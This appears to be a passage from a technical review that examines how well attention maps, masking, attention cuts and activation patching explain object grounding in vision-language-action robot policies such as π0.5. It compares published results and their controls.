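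They attribute the failure to the instruction having too little influence on the action. Instruction tokens supplied about 26% to 28% of what π0.5's action tokens took in on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot, measured by the length of the weighted value vectors. But "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" has only ten words, while the two cameras supply 512 patches. On LIBERO, the average word therefore contributed far more than the average patch, so the low total is not good evidence that the instruction was too weak to direct the arm.

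They also found that training on robot data changed what the instruction tokens mostly represent. They broke the tokens' averaged vectors down into 12 components, and calculated how much of the variation in each one depended on the scene and how much on the requested object. The part that only the scene explains is

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{object}}$$

where each *R*² is the share of the variation that the scene and object together, or the object alone, can account for. If the two together explain 90% and the object alone explains 30%, then 60% depends on the scene alone. After training on the robot tasks, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the object, in every layer they analysed from the second onwards. This fits a policy that has learned to recognise familiar scenes, though Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the change causes the failures.

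### Attention on the original object

The paper's evidence about attention maps is one example from π0.5. When the researchers changed the instruction from the tomato sauce to the BBQ sauce, attention from the name of the requested object stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped the tomato sauce under both instructions. The map therefore matched the robot's movement even when the movement didn't follow the instruction. Jiang and colleagues call the example representative and state that they do not claim attention played a causal role.

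This example may show a weakness with one object rather than a general failure to move attention when the instruction changes. The two names share the word "sauce", so some of the attention from "BBQ sauce" could land on either container even in a network that connects words with objects well. Zhang and colleagues also found that π0.5's name attention usually favours the requested object over the others, and that BBQ sauce is an exception.

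The 60 combinations of scene and object would have allowed a much better test. For each one, the researchers could have measured name attention on the requested object and on the original in the first frame, and recorded which of the two the robot grasped. Suppose the robot grasped the original in 50 of the 60 cases. If name attention had also stayed on the original in most of those 50, the policy might have failed to locate the requested object. If attention had moved to the requested object in most of them, the problem would more likely lie in how the policy turns that information into a movement.

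## Masking image regions and measuring the change in action

To check whether the bright regions of an attention map affect a policy's movement, researchers can hide one of those regions from the policy and see whether it plans a different movement. This test is more direct than moving the objects and changing the instructions, which can show only whether the policy finds the named object.

Hiding any part of an image may disturb a policy, so the experimenter also hides an equal area elsewhere and compares the effects. Suppose the butter covers 8 patches and is the brightest thing on the attention map. If hiding it moves the gripper's planned end point by 6 cm, and hiding 8 other patches moves it by 1 cm on average, the movement depends more on the butter's patches than on a typical part of the image. If both move it by 6 cm, the patches highlighted on the map affect the movement no more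 than the others do. π0.5 also starts each plan from random noise, so its movements vary a little even when nothing is hidden. Jiang and colleagues kept this noise fixed when they compared instructions, and a masking test needs to do the same.

Hiding the butter's pixels removes them from every layer and head at once. A large change in the movement therefore shows that it depends on that part of the image, but not that the information passed through the attention weights on the map.

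### Filtering a driving network's attention

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) applied an early version of this test to a network that steers a car. The network turned each camera image into a 10 by 20 grid of vectors and multiplied each vector by an attention weight before predicting how sharply to turn. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to select everything that might be relevant, and the rest of the network then determines what is. For example, the attention map highlights trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

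To remove such regions from the map, they drew 500 random points from it, with more points in brighter areas, and grouped nearby points into clusters. They then blacked out the area of each cluster and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. They counted a cluster as spurious if blacking it out made no difference. Spurious clusters made up 62% of the total in driving data from the company Comma.ai and 58% in highway data from a Hyundai research centre.

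Most of the bright regions therefore had no noticeable effect on steering, even though this network, unlike a VLA, passes everything it extracts from the current image through a single attention map. But the exact percentages mean little, because Kim and Canny don't state how large a change counted as an effect. Because they measured accuracy, a region that misled the network could also count as spurious if hiding it improved the prediction. They also didn't hide dark regions of equal area for comparison. If 40% of those had affected steering too, the bright regions would have been no more important than the dark ones.

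Some attention maps have no distinct regions to test by masking. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, produced "vague and verbose attention maps" that did not make the network easier to interpret.

### Hiding an equal area elsewhere

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, included the random-region control that Kim and Canny left out. Their vision-language model, DLR, breaks a question into steps, and at each step a small added module attends to the image and passes on what it extracts. The researchers hid either the regions with the highest attention in this module or the same number of random regions, then tested the model on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine details in images. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.7% with random regions hidden and to 36.5% with the most-attended regions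 hidden, a drop nearly eight times as large.

This is good evidence that the map marks the parts of the image that the answers depend on. But the researchers had trained the module's attention to do so, by giving DLR an extra reward when it answered correctly and this attention matched a map from another vision-language model. The result may not carry over to attention that wasn't trained this way.

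It also doesn't show that the information reached the answer through the module, because the rest of DLR receives the image separately. No model can answer a question about the colour of a small flag if the flag is hidden. The researchers could have given the same masked images to the model that DLR is based on. If that model's accuracy had fallen as much as DLR's, the map would show where the evidence is, but not how DLR uses it.

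Random regions can also be too mild a control. If they are scattered, most objects remain recognisable, whereas the attended regions may form a block that covers an entire object. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *See like a Robot*, dealt with this by moving the same mask to another part of the image. Their policy, SeeR-VLA, is a version of π0.5 that also receives the 3D position of each pixel relative to the gripper. In eight simulated pick-and-place tasks, they removed these coordinates for some pixels but left the colour image intact:

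| Coordinates removed | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| Scattered pixels | 52.5% |
| Same mask, moved to an irrelevant place | 51.5% |
| Robot and target object | 42.1% |

The moved mask has the same size and shape as the original, so the difference of about nine points must come from what the mask covers. SeeR-VLA evidently uses the coordinates of the robot, the object or both. The researchers chose the region by its contents and removed only geometric information, so the result is not evidence about attention. But the same control would work for a region chosen from an attention map.

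Lee and colleagues also filled the gap with a marker that the policy had learned during training as a stand-in for missing or very distant points. This should be less disruptive than an unfamiliar black shape, but success still fell below the 45.2% that ordinary π0.5 achieved on pick-and-place tasks without any coordinates. A policy that has learned to rely on a cue can do worse without it than one that never had it, so the size of a masking effect doesn't measure how much the task requires the cue.

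### Scoring regions with random masks

All these tests need someone to choose the regions first. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used random masks to calculate an Interventional Significance Score for every part of the image. They applied it to a version of π0.5 trained on 18 simulated tasks.

The policy first predicts a movement from the original images. The program then makes a blurred copy of each image and draws a random mask on a 7 by 7 grid, which it enlarges to the size of the image. The policy receives the original image where the mask is 1 and the blurred copy where it is 0, and predicts the movement again. The program records the squared distance δ between the two movements and adds it to the total for every place that the mask blurred. After *N* masks, the score for place *i* is

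$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta_k\,(1-m_{k,i})$$

where *m* is the value of the mask at that place and *p* is the probability that a mask leaves the place unblurred. Each place is blurred in about *N*(1 − *p*) masks, so its score is roughly the average change in movement when a mask blurs it.

In a small example with *p* = 0.5, the image has three regions, and four masks have these effects:

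| Blurred regions | Change in movement (δ) |
|---|---|
| Butter and basket | 5 |
| Butter and table | 4 |
| Basket and table | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The butter scores (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, the basket (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and the table (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. We would expect these scores if blurring the butter contributes 4 to the change in action, the basket 1 and the table nothing. The table still scores more than half as much as the butter because every mask that blurs it also blurs the butter or the basket. Zhang, Xu and colleagues rely mainly on the ranking, which is correct, but the scores don't measure the size of each region's effect.

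They used 100 masks and set *p* to 0.3. Their algorithm defines *p* as the probability of keeping a location, so a typical mask blurs 70% of the image. Elsewhere they call *p* the masking ratio, which would mean that 30% is blurred. The difference matters because a mostly blurred image is much less like the images the policy was trained on.

The map is also coarse. Each of the 49 cells covers about five of π0.5's patches, so the score can't reliably separate the butter from a gripper that is about to close on it. Blurring may also leave a yellow smudge that the policy can still use to locate the butter. The score would then underestimate how much the policy relies on seeing the butter's position.

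Computing the score for one moment took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, which is all that an attention map requires. The policy plans a new movement every 0.4 seconds, so the method is practical only for analysing recorded episodes.

### The nuisance ratio and success

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then asked whether a policy that relies on irrelevant parts of the image succeeds less often. The simulator divided each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and a nuisance region containing everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. Their Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the highest-scoring places that lie in the nuisance region. On a grid of 256 patches, the top tenth is 26 patches, and if 8 of them show the wall, the ratio is 0.31.

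The researchers tested the policy on its 18 training tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts at each task for each of five random seeds. The ratio for the top tenth had a −0.77 correlation with success, so tasks with higher ratios tended to have lower success rates. This was the strongest correlation among five cutoffs between 1% and 20%. However, they report only slightly weaker correlations at the lowest and highest cutoffs, so the choice of cutoff probably doesn't explain the relationship.

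A more serious problem is that the tasks differ in many other ways. The policy succeeded in 59% of attempts at the training tasks and 24% at the new ones. An unfamiliar scene could make the policy both more sensitive to the background and more likely to fail, without the sensitivity causing the failures. A very small object leaves more of the image in the nuisance region, which raises the ratio expected by chance, and it may also be harder to grasp. The five seeds don't help, because they repeat the same 41 tasks, and many tasks had the same success rate with every seed.

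It would be more convincing to compare policies on the same task, for instance after training some of them with varied backgrounds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report the correlation only for their own score, so it isn't known whether a ratio based on attention would predict success as well.

### A comparison with attention maps

The paper does compare the score with attention in another test. The researchers altered only the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes, by adding texture, warping the image or covering parts of it with blurred patches. They measured how much each kind of map changed and how much the predicted movement changed, on the assumption that a faithful map should change more when the movement does:

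| Map | Correlation with the change in movement, for the three alterations |
|---|---|
| Interventional Significance Score | 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 |
| Length of the image tokens' vectors | 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 |

This test probably favours the Interventional Significance Score, because the score is calculated from changes in predicted movement. If adding texture to the wall makes the policy's movements less stable, the distances that make up the score change too. Attention weights are not calculated from the policy's output. For the blurred patches, the test also used the same kind of random mask as the score.

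The attention in this comparison comes from the last layer of the vision encoder, before the image is combined with the instruction, and measures how much attention each patch receives from all the other patches. It is neither name attention nor action attention. For a given image, the map would be the same whether the instruction named the butter or the milk. The results therefore provide no evidence about the attention maps that researchers usually present as signs of grounding.

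The test also measures only how much a map changes, not whether it highlights the right place. A map that shifted to an irrelevant corner whenever the movement changed could still score very well.

In a separate test of stability, the researchers added noise to the nuisance regions and found that their maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.995, compared with 0.959 for attention. This advantage may also be partly an artefact, because every region's score includes what it gains from being blurred along with others, and this makes the maps look alike. In the example with the butter, basket and table, the scores are 4.5, 3 and 2.5. If the butter's and table's scores are swapped, the map highlights the wrong region, but its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.89. If the map instead uses the regions' separate contributions of 4, 1 and 0, the same swap gives a similarity of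 only 0.06.

### Unfamiliar images, redundant cues and names

A policy trained only on intact images may react to the mask itself as well as to the missing information. Comparing with a mask of the same size elsewhere helps to account for this, but not perfectly, because a mask in the middle of the table may be more disruptive than the same mask on the wall. What fills the masked region may matter too, and Shi and colleagues interpret each drop in performance based on both the region they hid and what they replaced it with. It is best to repeat the test with several kinds of filling and trust only the differences that persist.

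Masking can also miss a region that matters. If the butter appears in both the main camera and the wrist camera, hiding it in one may change nothing because the policy can still see it in the other. Random masks are better at detecting such regions, since they sometimes hide both views at once. Suppose the movement changes by 4 only when both views of the butter are blurred, and each mask independently blurs 70% of the places in each image. Each view of the butter then scores 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.96 for a region that doesn't matter.

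For grounding, the main limitation is that a large effect doesn't show that the policy used the name to choose the object. A policy with a scene shortcut might always pick up the butter and use the camera to guide its grasp. Hiding the butter would then change the movement considerably, even if the instruction had asked for the milk.

To test this, the experimenter could hide the butter and the milk separately under both instructions. If the policy uses the name to select the object, hiding the butter should change the action a lot when the instruction asks for butter and only a little when it asks for milk. Hiding the milk should have the opposite pattern. If hiding the butter changes the action equally a lot under both instructions, the policy is responding to the butter for some other reason. The test works best early in the episode, before the arm has approached either object.

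### Planting a known cause

All of these methods are hard to judge because nobody knows for certain which part of the image caused a given movement. Researchers can get around this by training a network to respond to something they have chosen, a planted association called a trojan. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with networks that classify photographs. They added small pictures to a few training images and changed the labels, so that a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made one network classify it as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time.

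They then tested 16 methods of mapping which parts of an image influence a network's answer. They calculated how well each method's map matched the location of the added picture in 100 images, and compared the result with that of an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both networks they tested. Occlusion is a form of region masking that covers one part of the image at a time and records how the answer changes. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

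This is encouraging for masking, but the test suited it unusually well. The added picture was compact, covered about 8% of the image and could determine the answer by itself. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works less well on very small features, very large ones and combinations of several features. A robot's movement may depend on the positions of the gripper, the butter and the basket together, which is much closer to those cases. Also, none of the 16 methods used attention weights, and both networks were convolutional rather than transformers.

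The same approach could test attention maps directly. Researchers could train a robot policy to pick up the milk whenever a red sticker is on the table and to follow the instruction otherwise. They would first confirm that adding and removing the sticker changes which object the robot picks up. Then they could check whether action attention highlights the sticker. A map that highlighted the milk and not the sticker would be plausible but would omit the reason for the choice.

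### Training attention with masking results

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, used masking to improve a policy rather than explain it. They began with π0.5 trained on real tasks that require very precise movements, such as inserting a straw into a cup or plugging a connector into a circuit board. They hid a whole camera view or blurred a block of four patches, and measured the region's relevance as

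$$r(S) = L(\text{image with } S \text{ hidden}) - L(\text{image})$$

where *L* is the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. They kept the random noise and all other inputs the same, so only the hidden region could account for the difference.

A small additional network, the gaze head, learned from these measurements to predict which patches mattered most. The researchers then trained the policy further, penalizing any difference between its action attention and the gaze head's prediction. The share of action attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%, and the success rate in 200 real trials rose from 77.0% to 91.5%.

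In another version, they trained the gaze head without the masking results, and its predictions became almost uniform across the image. With its attention pulled towards these predictions, the policy succeeded in 15 of 40 trials on two of the tasks, compared with 37 of 40 for the full method. This suggests that the attention target matters, but doesn't show that it has to be in the right place. As in the experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, a useful control would be an equally compact target in an irrelevant part of the image.

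A test with clutter gives little reason to think that the improved policy had learned to ignore irrelevant objects. Adding LEGO pieces around the target reduced the original policy's successes from 18 to 13 out of 20, and the improved policy's from 19 to 15. Under strong lighting, both policies succeeded 11 times out of 20. With so few trials, the two policies could be equally sensitive to these changes.

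Zhu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can preserve the original policy's mistakes. If that policy had learned to locate the cup from a mark on the table, hiding the mark would increase the policy's error, so the gaze head would learn to highlight the mark. They also describe their measurements as estimates of relevance rather than strong causal effects, partly because masked images are unfamiliar to the policy.

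Even if the gaze head finds the right regions, these tasks don't test whether the policy connects names with objects. Each task had 200 demonstrations, and the instruction for inserting a straw never had to specify which of two cups to use. Putting a red cup and a blue cup on the table and naming one of them would show whether the improved attention and the arm follow the name.

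## Cutting attention connections inside robot policies

Hiding the butter in a robot policy's input image can show that the robot's movement depends on the butter's pixels, but not how the information gets from the image to the arm. An attention cut tests one route at a time because it removes only the chosen connections and leaves the image and instruction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used such cuts to find out why π0.5 can attend to a moved object and still move the arm to where the object used to be.

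### Name attention follows the object, but the arm does not

The researchers first recorded where the gripper closed in six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on five LIBERO-Object tasks. They counted an episode as a reach if the gripper first closed on the requested object. When they swapped that object's position with another object's and kept the instruction the same, five of the models went to the requested object's training position in 796 of 800 episodes and reached the object in none. The sixth, π0.5, went to the training position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the object in 42.

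They then kept the scene the same and named a different object in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA mostly took the scene shortcut and went for the scene's usual object. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly took the instruction shortcut and went to the place where the newly named object had been in training. In 200 episodes, π0.5 took the instruction shortcut 157 times, went for the scene's usual object 36 times, and reached the named object only twice.

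In the first camera frame of the same scenes, π0.5's name attention was 4.5 times the image average on the named object, 2.3 times the average on whatever stood at that object's training place, and no higher than average on the scene's usual object. A heatmap would therefore usually have highlighted the right object, even though the arm almost never went to it in this test.

π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which name attention follows moved objects. Zhang and colleagues measured it again after the general robot training, and once more after further training on LIBERO. π0.5 still had the ability at both stages. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost it before they were trained on LIBERO, so the LIBERO demonstrations can't be the cause. π0.5's varied training data, which included examples of locating objects in web images, may have preserved it,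 but nobody has tested this.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

The word "butter" in the instruction can influence π0.5's action tokens by two routes. In the image route, which Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, so the butter's patches can take in the information that the robot should fetch butter. The action tokens then attend to those patches. In the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction itself.

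In name attention, the word attends to the image, whereas the image route requires information to pass from the word to the patches. Zhang and colleagues checked this second direction separately by changing only the object's name and measuring how much each image token's keys changed. In π0.5, the keys on the named object's patches typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those on patches containing neither named object. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest.

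The researchers then cut each route in every layer and head, at each of the ten steps that produce a movement. If π0.5 does not use the object's location, cutting the image route should not change the number of reaches. If the direct route pulls the arm back to the training place, cutting that route should increase the number of reaches.

They counted reaches conservatively, leaving out the two tasks in which the swap had put the requested object at the suite's other training place. The episodes from those tasks stayed in the total, so the highest possible count is 120 out of 200. These are the results for π0.5 after the swap:

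| Route cut | Reached the object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The last column includes the two tasks in which reaches don't count, so it can exceed the number of reaches.)

Cutting the image route eliminated the reaches, while cutting the direct route raised them from 24% to 53% of the episodes in which a reach could count. A larger run of 250 episodes per condition, which shared some starting states with the first, gave 35 reaches with no cut, 0 with the image route cut and 71 with the direct route cut.

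Action attention did not reflect the improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured it before the arm moved, so it could not simply have been following the gripper. In the median episode, cutting the image route lowered action attention on the object's patches to 0.54 times its normal value, but cutting the direct route left it at 1.04 times. Heatmaps from the normal policy and the one without the direct route would therefore look almost identical, even though the two policies differed greatly in how often they reached the object.

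The likely reason is that the cut removed a competing influence. Before the cut, the action tokens drew on the object's patches but also on the instruction, which favoured the old place. An attention map shows only image patches, so it doesn't show the instruction's influence on the arm.

### What the cuts establish

Cutting a connection can show that it is necessary for a behaviour under the experiment's conditions. Here, π0.5 needed the image route to reach moved objects. Blocking only the requested object's name from the image tokens also reduced the reaches to 0, so the effect depends on the name, not just on the rest of the sentence.

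A policy can also fail because a cut puts it in a state that never occurred in training, as probably happened in some of the VLA-Trace experiments. That is unlikely here. The cut to the image route had not disabled the arm, since π0.5 still reached the requested object in 213 of 250 episodes when the objects were in their usual places. Such a failure is even less likely to explain why reaches increased when the researchers cut the direct route.

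The opposite inference, that a connection does nothing because cutting it changes nothing, is much weaker. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route, compared with all 200 normally. When the object is in its usual place, both routes lead to it, so either can make up for the loss of the other. The direct route's large effect shows up only when the object is moved.

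The cuts also don't separate sight from memory perfectly. π0.5's instruction tokens attend to the image, so the direct route can carry visual information too. The shortcut also depends on more than the words that name the object. When the researchers stopped the action tokens from attending to those words but left the rest of the instruction, there were 30 reaches, compared with 29 without a cut. The other words had probably taken in the object's identity from the name. With both routes cut, the arm still closed at the training place in 86 episodes, so the scene itself must lead it there to some extent.

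π0 shows that the same route can do different things in different networks. Cutting its direct route changed almost nothing, with 198 of 200 episodes ending at the training place instead of 197. Cutting its image route sent the arm to the suite's other training place in 72 episodes. π0's image tokens therefore pass on something that affects the destination, but it points to a remembered place and not to the moved object. Calling this a "grounding pathway" makes sense for π0.5 but not for π0.

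Zhang and colleagues also tested what information the direct route carries by giving the action tokens one instruction and the image tokens another. When both received the usual instruction about alphabet soup, the gripper first closed where the soup had been in training in 29 of 50 episodes and on the soup itself in 21. When the action tokens instead received an instruction about a different object, or no instruction, the gripper first closed at the training location in 9 episodes and on the soup in 41.

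In the orange juice scene, when the action tokens had an instruction about another object and the image tokens still had the one about the juice, the arm went to that other object's position in training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action tokens had the usual instruction or none. This is better evidence of an instruction shortcut than the cut alone, because the researchers could predict where the substituted instruction would send the arm. However, they ran this test on only two tasks.

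### Using the two routes to correct the movement

Cutting the direct route still left many moved objects out of reach. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed Pathway-Separated Guidance, which weakens the direct route and strengthens the image route without further training. At each of its ten steps, π0.5 predicts a velocity *v*, which determines how the planned movement changes. The method also computes the velocity with each route blocked, and combines the three predictions:

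$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,(v - v_{\text{no image}}) - b\,(v - v_{\text{no direct}})$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of the image route, and the second estimates the effect of the direct route. The researchers set *a* to 5 and *b* to 1. For the image route, they block only the main camera's tokens from attending to object names, which is a narrower cut than in the experiment above.

Suppose a positive velocity moves the arm towards the butter's new position, and π0.5 predicts −2, which would take the arm to the old one. Without the image route the prediction is −2.5, so the image route contributes 0.5. Without the direct route it is −0.5, so the direct route contributes −1.5. The correction adds five times the image route's contribution and subtracts the direct route's, which gives −2 + 5 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and moves the arm towards the butter. Removing only the direct route would have left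 the velocity at −0.5, still towards the old position.

In 500 episodes covering all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped objects, guidance raised the share of reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. These figures include reaches at the suite's other training place. Without the five tasks affected, the share of reaches rose from 14.0% to 46.4%. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen *a* and *b* using some of the same tasks, but reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the ones used for that choice.

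An earlier method called CAG, which strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, achieved only 26.6%. For the alphabet soup, it reduced reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the failures ended where the soup had been in training. This is consistent with the instruction having two opposing effects and CAG amplifying both.

The effect of guidance varied widely between objects. It raised reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but the arm never reached for the ketchup, salad dressing or BBQ sauce, with or without guidance. Name attention partly predicted where guidance would help. For four of the five objects examined, the object's own name drew more attention to it than any other name did, and guidance added between 21 and 36 reaches out of 50. For the fifth, the BBQ sauce, another name drew more attention to it than its own, and guidance added none. In π0, whose name attention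 doesn't follow moved objects, the same method added only 6 reaches in 500 episodes. An attention map can therefore help predict whether a correction will work even when it fails to predict where the arm goes, although five objects are too few to say how reliably.

### How far the object has moved

Distance has a large effect on these results. In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved three LIBERO-Goal objects to new positions and left their training places empty. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a reach:

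| Policy | Less than 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0.5 with guidance | 100% | 100% | 50% |

π0-FAST reached most objects that had moved less than 20 cm, although its name attention doesn't reliably follow them. Reaching an object after a short move is therefore weak evidence that a policy has connected its name with its new position. The policy may head for the old place and correct its course when the object comes close to the gripper. This fits the earlier finding that action attention to an object falls with its distance from the gripper, but the researchers didn't repeat the cuts at different distances, which would have tested the idea more directly.

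For objects more than 30 cm away, they also replaced the image route's contribution with a push towards the object's true position. Successful reaches rose to 81%, compared with 50% for guidance. The arm could evidently get to most of these places, so the main limitation was the direction it received.

### Conflicting results when only the instruction changes

Jiang and colleagues also changed only the instruction, and π0.5 approached the scene's original object in 86.5% of trials. In the five scenes that Zhang and colleagues selected, it went to the original object in only 18% of episodes.

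π0.5 rarely followed the new instruction in either study. It approached the requested object in 13.0% of Jiang and colleagues' trials, and Zhang and colleagues measured the same rate in LIBERO-PRO's version of the test, which has one new request for each of the ten scenes. Ten of those 13 percentage points came from a single scene in which the alphabet soup was already in the same place as in training, so an instruction shortcut would also have succeeded.

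The choice of objects explains part of the disagreement about the remaining episodes. Judging by the distances Zhang and colleagues report, the suite's ten objects are split evenly between two training places. Four of the nine possible replacements for any original object therefore share its training place, and in those cases both shortcuts lead to the original. Only Jiang and colleagues included pairs that share a training place.

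But this is probably not the whole explanation. If the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' test were distributed like those in the full suite, the rates Zhang and colleagues measured imply that the arm would go to the original object a little over half the time, rather than the observed 86.5%. An instruction shortcut should also have led the arm to a third object in many of the other trials, because there is often one where the requested object was during training. Yet the original and requested objects together account for 99.5% of the approaches Jiang and colleagues report.

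Differences in scoring don't explain the different results either. Jiang and colleagues counted approaches and Zhang and colleagues counted first gripper closes, but in 69.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials the robot completed the whole task with the original object. The remaining possible explanation is the checkpoint, the particular set of trained weights. Zhang and colleagues used the public version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, which succeeded in 98.0% of ordinary LIBERO-Object episodes. The version that Jiang and colleagues tested succeeded in 98.2%. The two checkpoints could still have learned different shortcuts, but we won't know until someone runs both on the same pairs and records where the gripper first closes.

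Both studies found weak attention to the name "BBQ sauce", but we can't tell from Jiang and colleagues' example which shortcut the policy used. The robot picked up the tomato sauce instead, which seems to have been in the same place during training as the BBQ sauce, so either shortcut would have led to it.

### Swapping internal states between runs

Activation patching replaces information rather than removing it as a cut does. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the vectors of chosen tokens from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and lets the second run finish. If the output changes as expected from the copied information, the vectors carry that information and the later layers can use it. Because the copied vectors come from a real run, patching should usually disturb the network less than cutting does.

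Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, used patching on π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They photographed 13 pairs of household objects, each in two arrangements with the objects' positions exchanged. They then measured how far a patch shifted the planned path towards the other object:

$$E = \frac{(\tau_{\text{patch}} - \tau_{\text{orig}}) \cdot (\tau_{\text{other}} - \tau_{\text{orig}})}{\lVert \tau_{\text{other}} - \tau_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2}$$

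Each τ is a planned path, written as a list of positions. The three paths are the one after patching, the original, and the one the policy plans in the same scene when asked for the other object. *E* is 0 if the patch has no effect in the direction of that last path and 1 if it moves the path all the way.

The simplest comparison uses two runs with the same scene, an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The instruction names the apple in one run and the banana in the other. The researchers copied only the image tokens from the banana run into the apple run. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot this had no effect, because their image tokens can't attend to the instruction and so were identical in both runs. In π0.5, copying them in the middle layers redirected the planned path towards the banana. The photographs were the same, so the image tokens must have differed because of the instruction.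 This supports the image route with real scenes and a different method.

Another comparison separates the object's identity from its location. In the recipient run, the apple is on the left and the instruction asks for the apple. In the donor run, the banana is on the left and the instruction asks for the banana, so both paths lead left. When Swann and colleagues copied the vector for the word "banana" from an early layer of the donor run into the recipient run, the path turned right, to where the banana was in the recipient's scene. The vector must therefore have carried the object's identity, not its location in the donor scene.

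In later layers, copying the text tokens had little effect in this comparison, but it redirected the path when the two runs had targets in different places, even if the instructions were identical and only the objects' positions differed. By that stage, the text tokens carried the target's location. An attention map over the image can't show this, because an action token may get the banana's location by attending to a word. The direct route in π0.5 may therefore carry some correct information about location, although its overall effect in the swapped LIBERO scenes was harmful.

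*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found a different pattern in nine vision-language models by comparing pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Replacing the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, while replacing the image tokens reproduced most of the effect. The tokens that hold the relevant information therefore seem to vary with the model, the layer and the question.

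Even when the information is in the image tokens, it may not be in the patches that show the object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking about the order of coloured squares in pictures. Copying only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer. Also copying the strips of background around them made the model give the answer that fitted the copied order. So a bright patch beside the butter might carry information about where the butter is, even though it looks like a miss on the heatmap.

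Swann and colleagues found that the action tokens get most of the relevant information in a few layers. In π0.5, replacing what they receive in three adjacent layers moved the planned path more than 70% of the way to the other object. The researchers then trained a version in which the action tokens can attend to the images and instruction only in layers 14 to 16. On real robots it succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for a version that uses all 18 layers. VLA-Trace also found the strongest attention between action and image at layer 14. A heatmap that averages all the layers may therefore consist mostly of weights that matter little to the movement. But the restricted version was trained with most of these connections missing, so its success shows only that a policy can learn to do without them. The ordinary π0.5 may still use them.

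The patching covers only the start of each episode, with two possible target locations, and it measures planned paths, not where a moving arm ends up. Swann and colleagues also note that information they can transfer through certain tokens may also exist elsewhere.

### A fast approximation that fails in π0.5

Patching requires a new run for every layer and group of tokens. Attribution patching is a cheaper alternative that estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients. If *M* is the error in the predicted movement and *a* is the vector of interest, the estimated effect of replacing the corrupted vector with the clean one is

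$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{corrupt}})$$

This approximation assumes that the error changes linearly between the two vectors. For example, suppose *a* is a single number and the error is 1 − *a*³. The corrupted run has *a* = 0 and the clean run has *a* = 1. Copying the clean value into the corrupted run lowers the error from 1 to 0, but the gradient at *a* = 0 is 0, so the approximation predicts no effect.

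In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the approximation with real patching in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took recorded steps from LIBERO's ten long tasks and altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions, naming absent objects or deleting the text. They then patched layers in the part of each network that generates movement.

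The correlation between the effects estimated by the approximation and those measured by real patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not distinguishable from zero. Part of the problem was with instructions that reversed a direction, such as "left" in place of "right". For these, the approximation predicted almost no effect in several layers where real patching found a large one. But leaving out those instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

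A study that relied on the fast method could therefore have identified the important layers well in one policy and poorly in the other, and nothing in the method's output would have revealed the difference. The result is also a reason to be cautious about gradient-weighted attention in π0.5, which relies on a similar assumption about small changes. But Wulff and Cangelosi tested neither attention weights nor image patches, so their result doesn't show that such maps are wrong.

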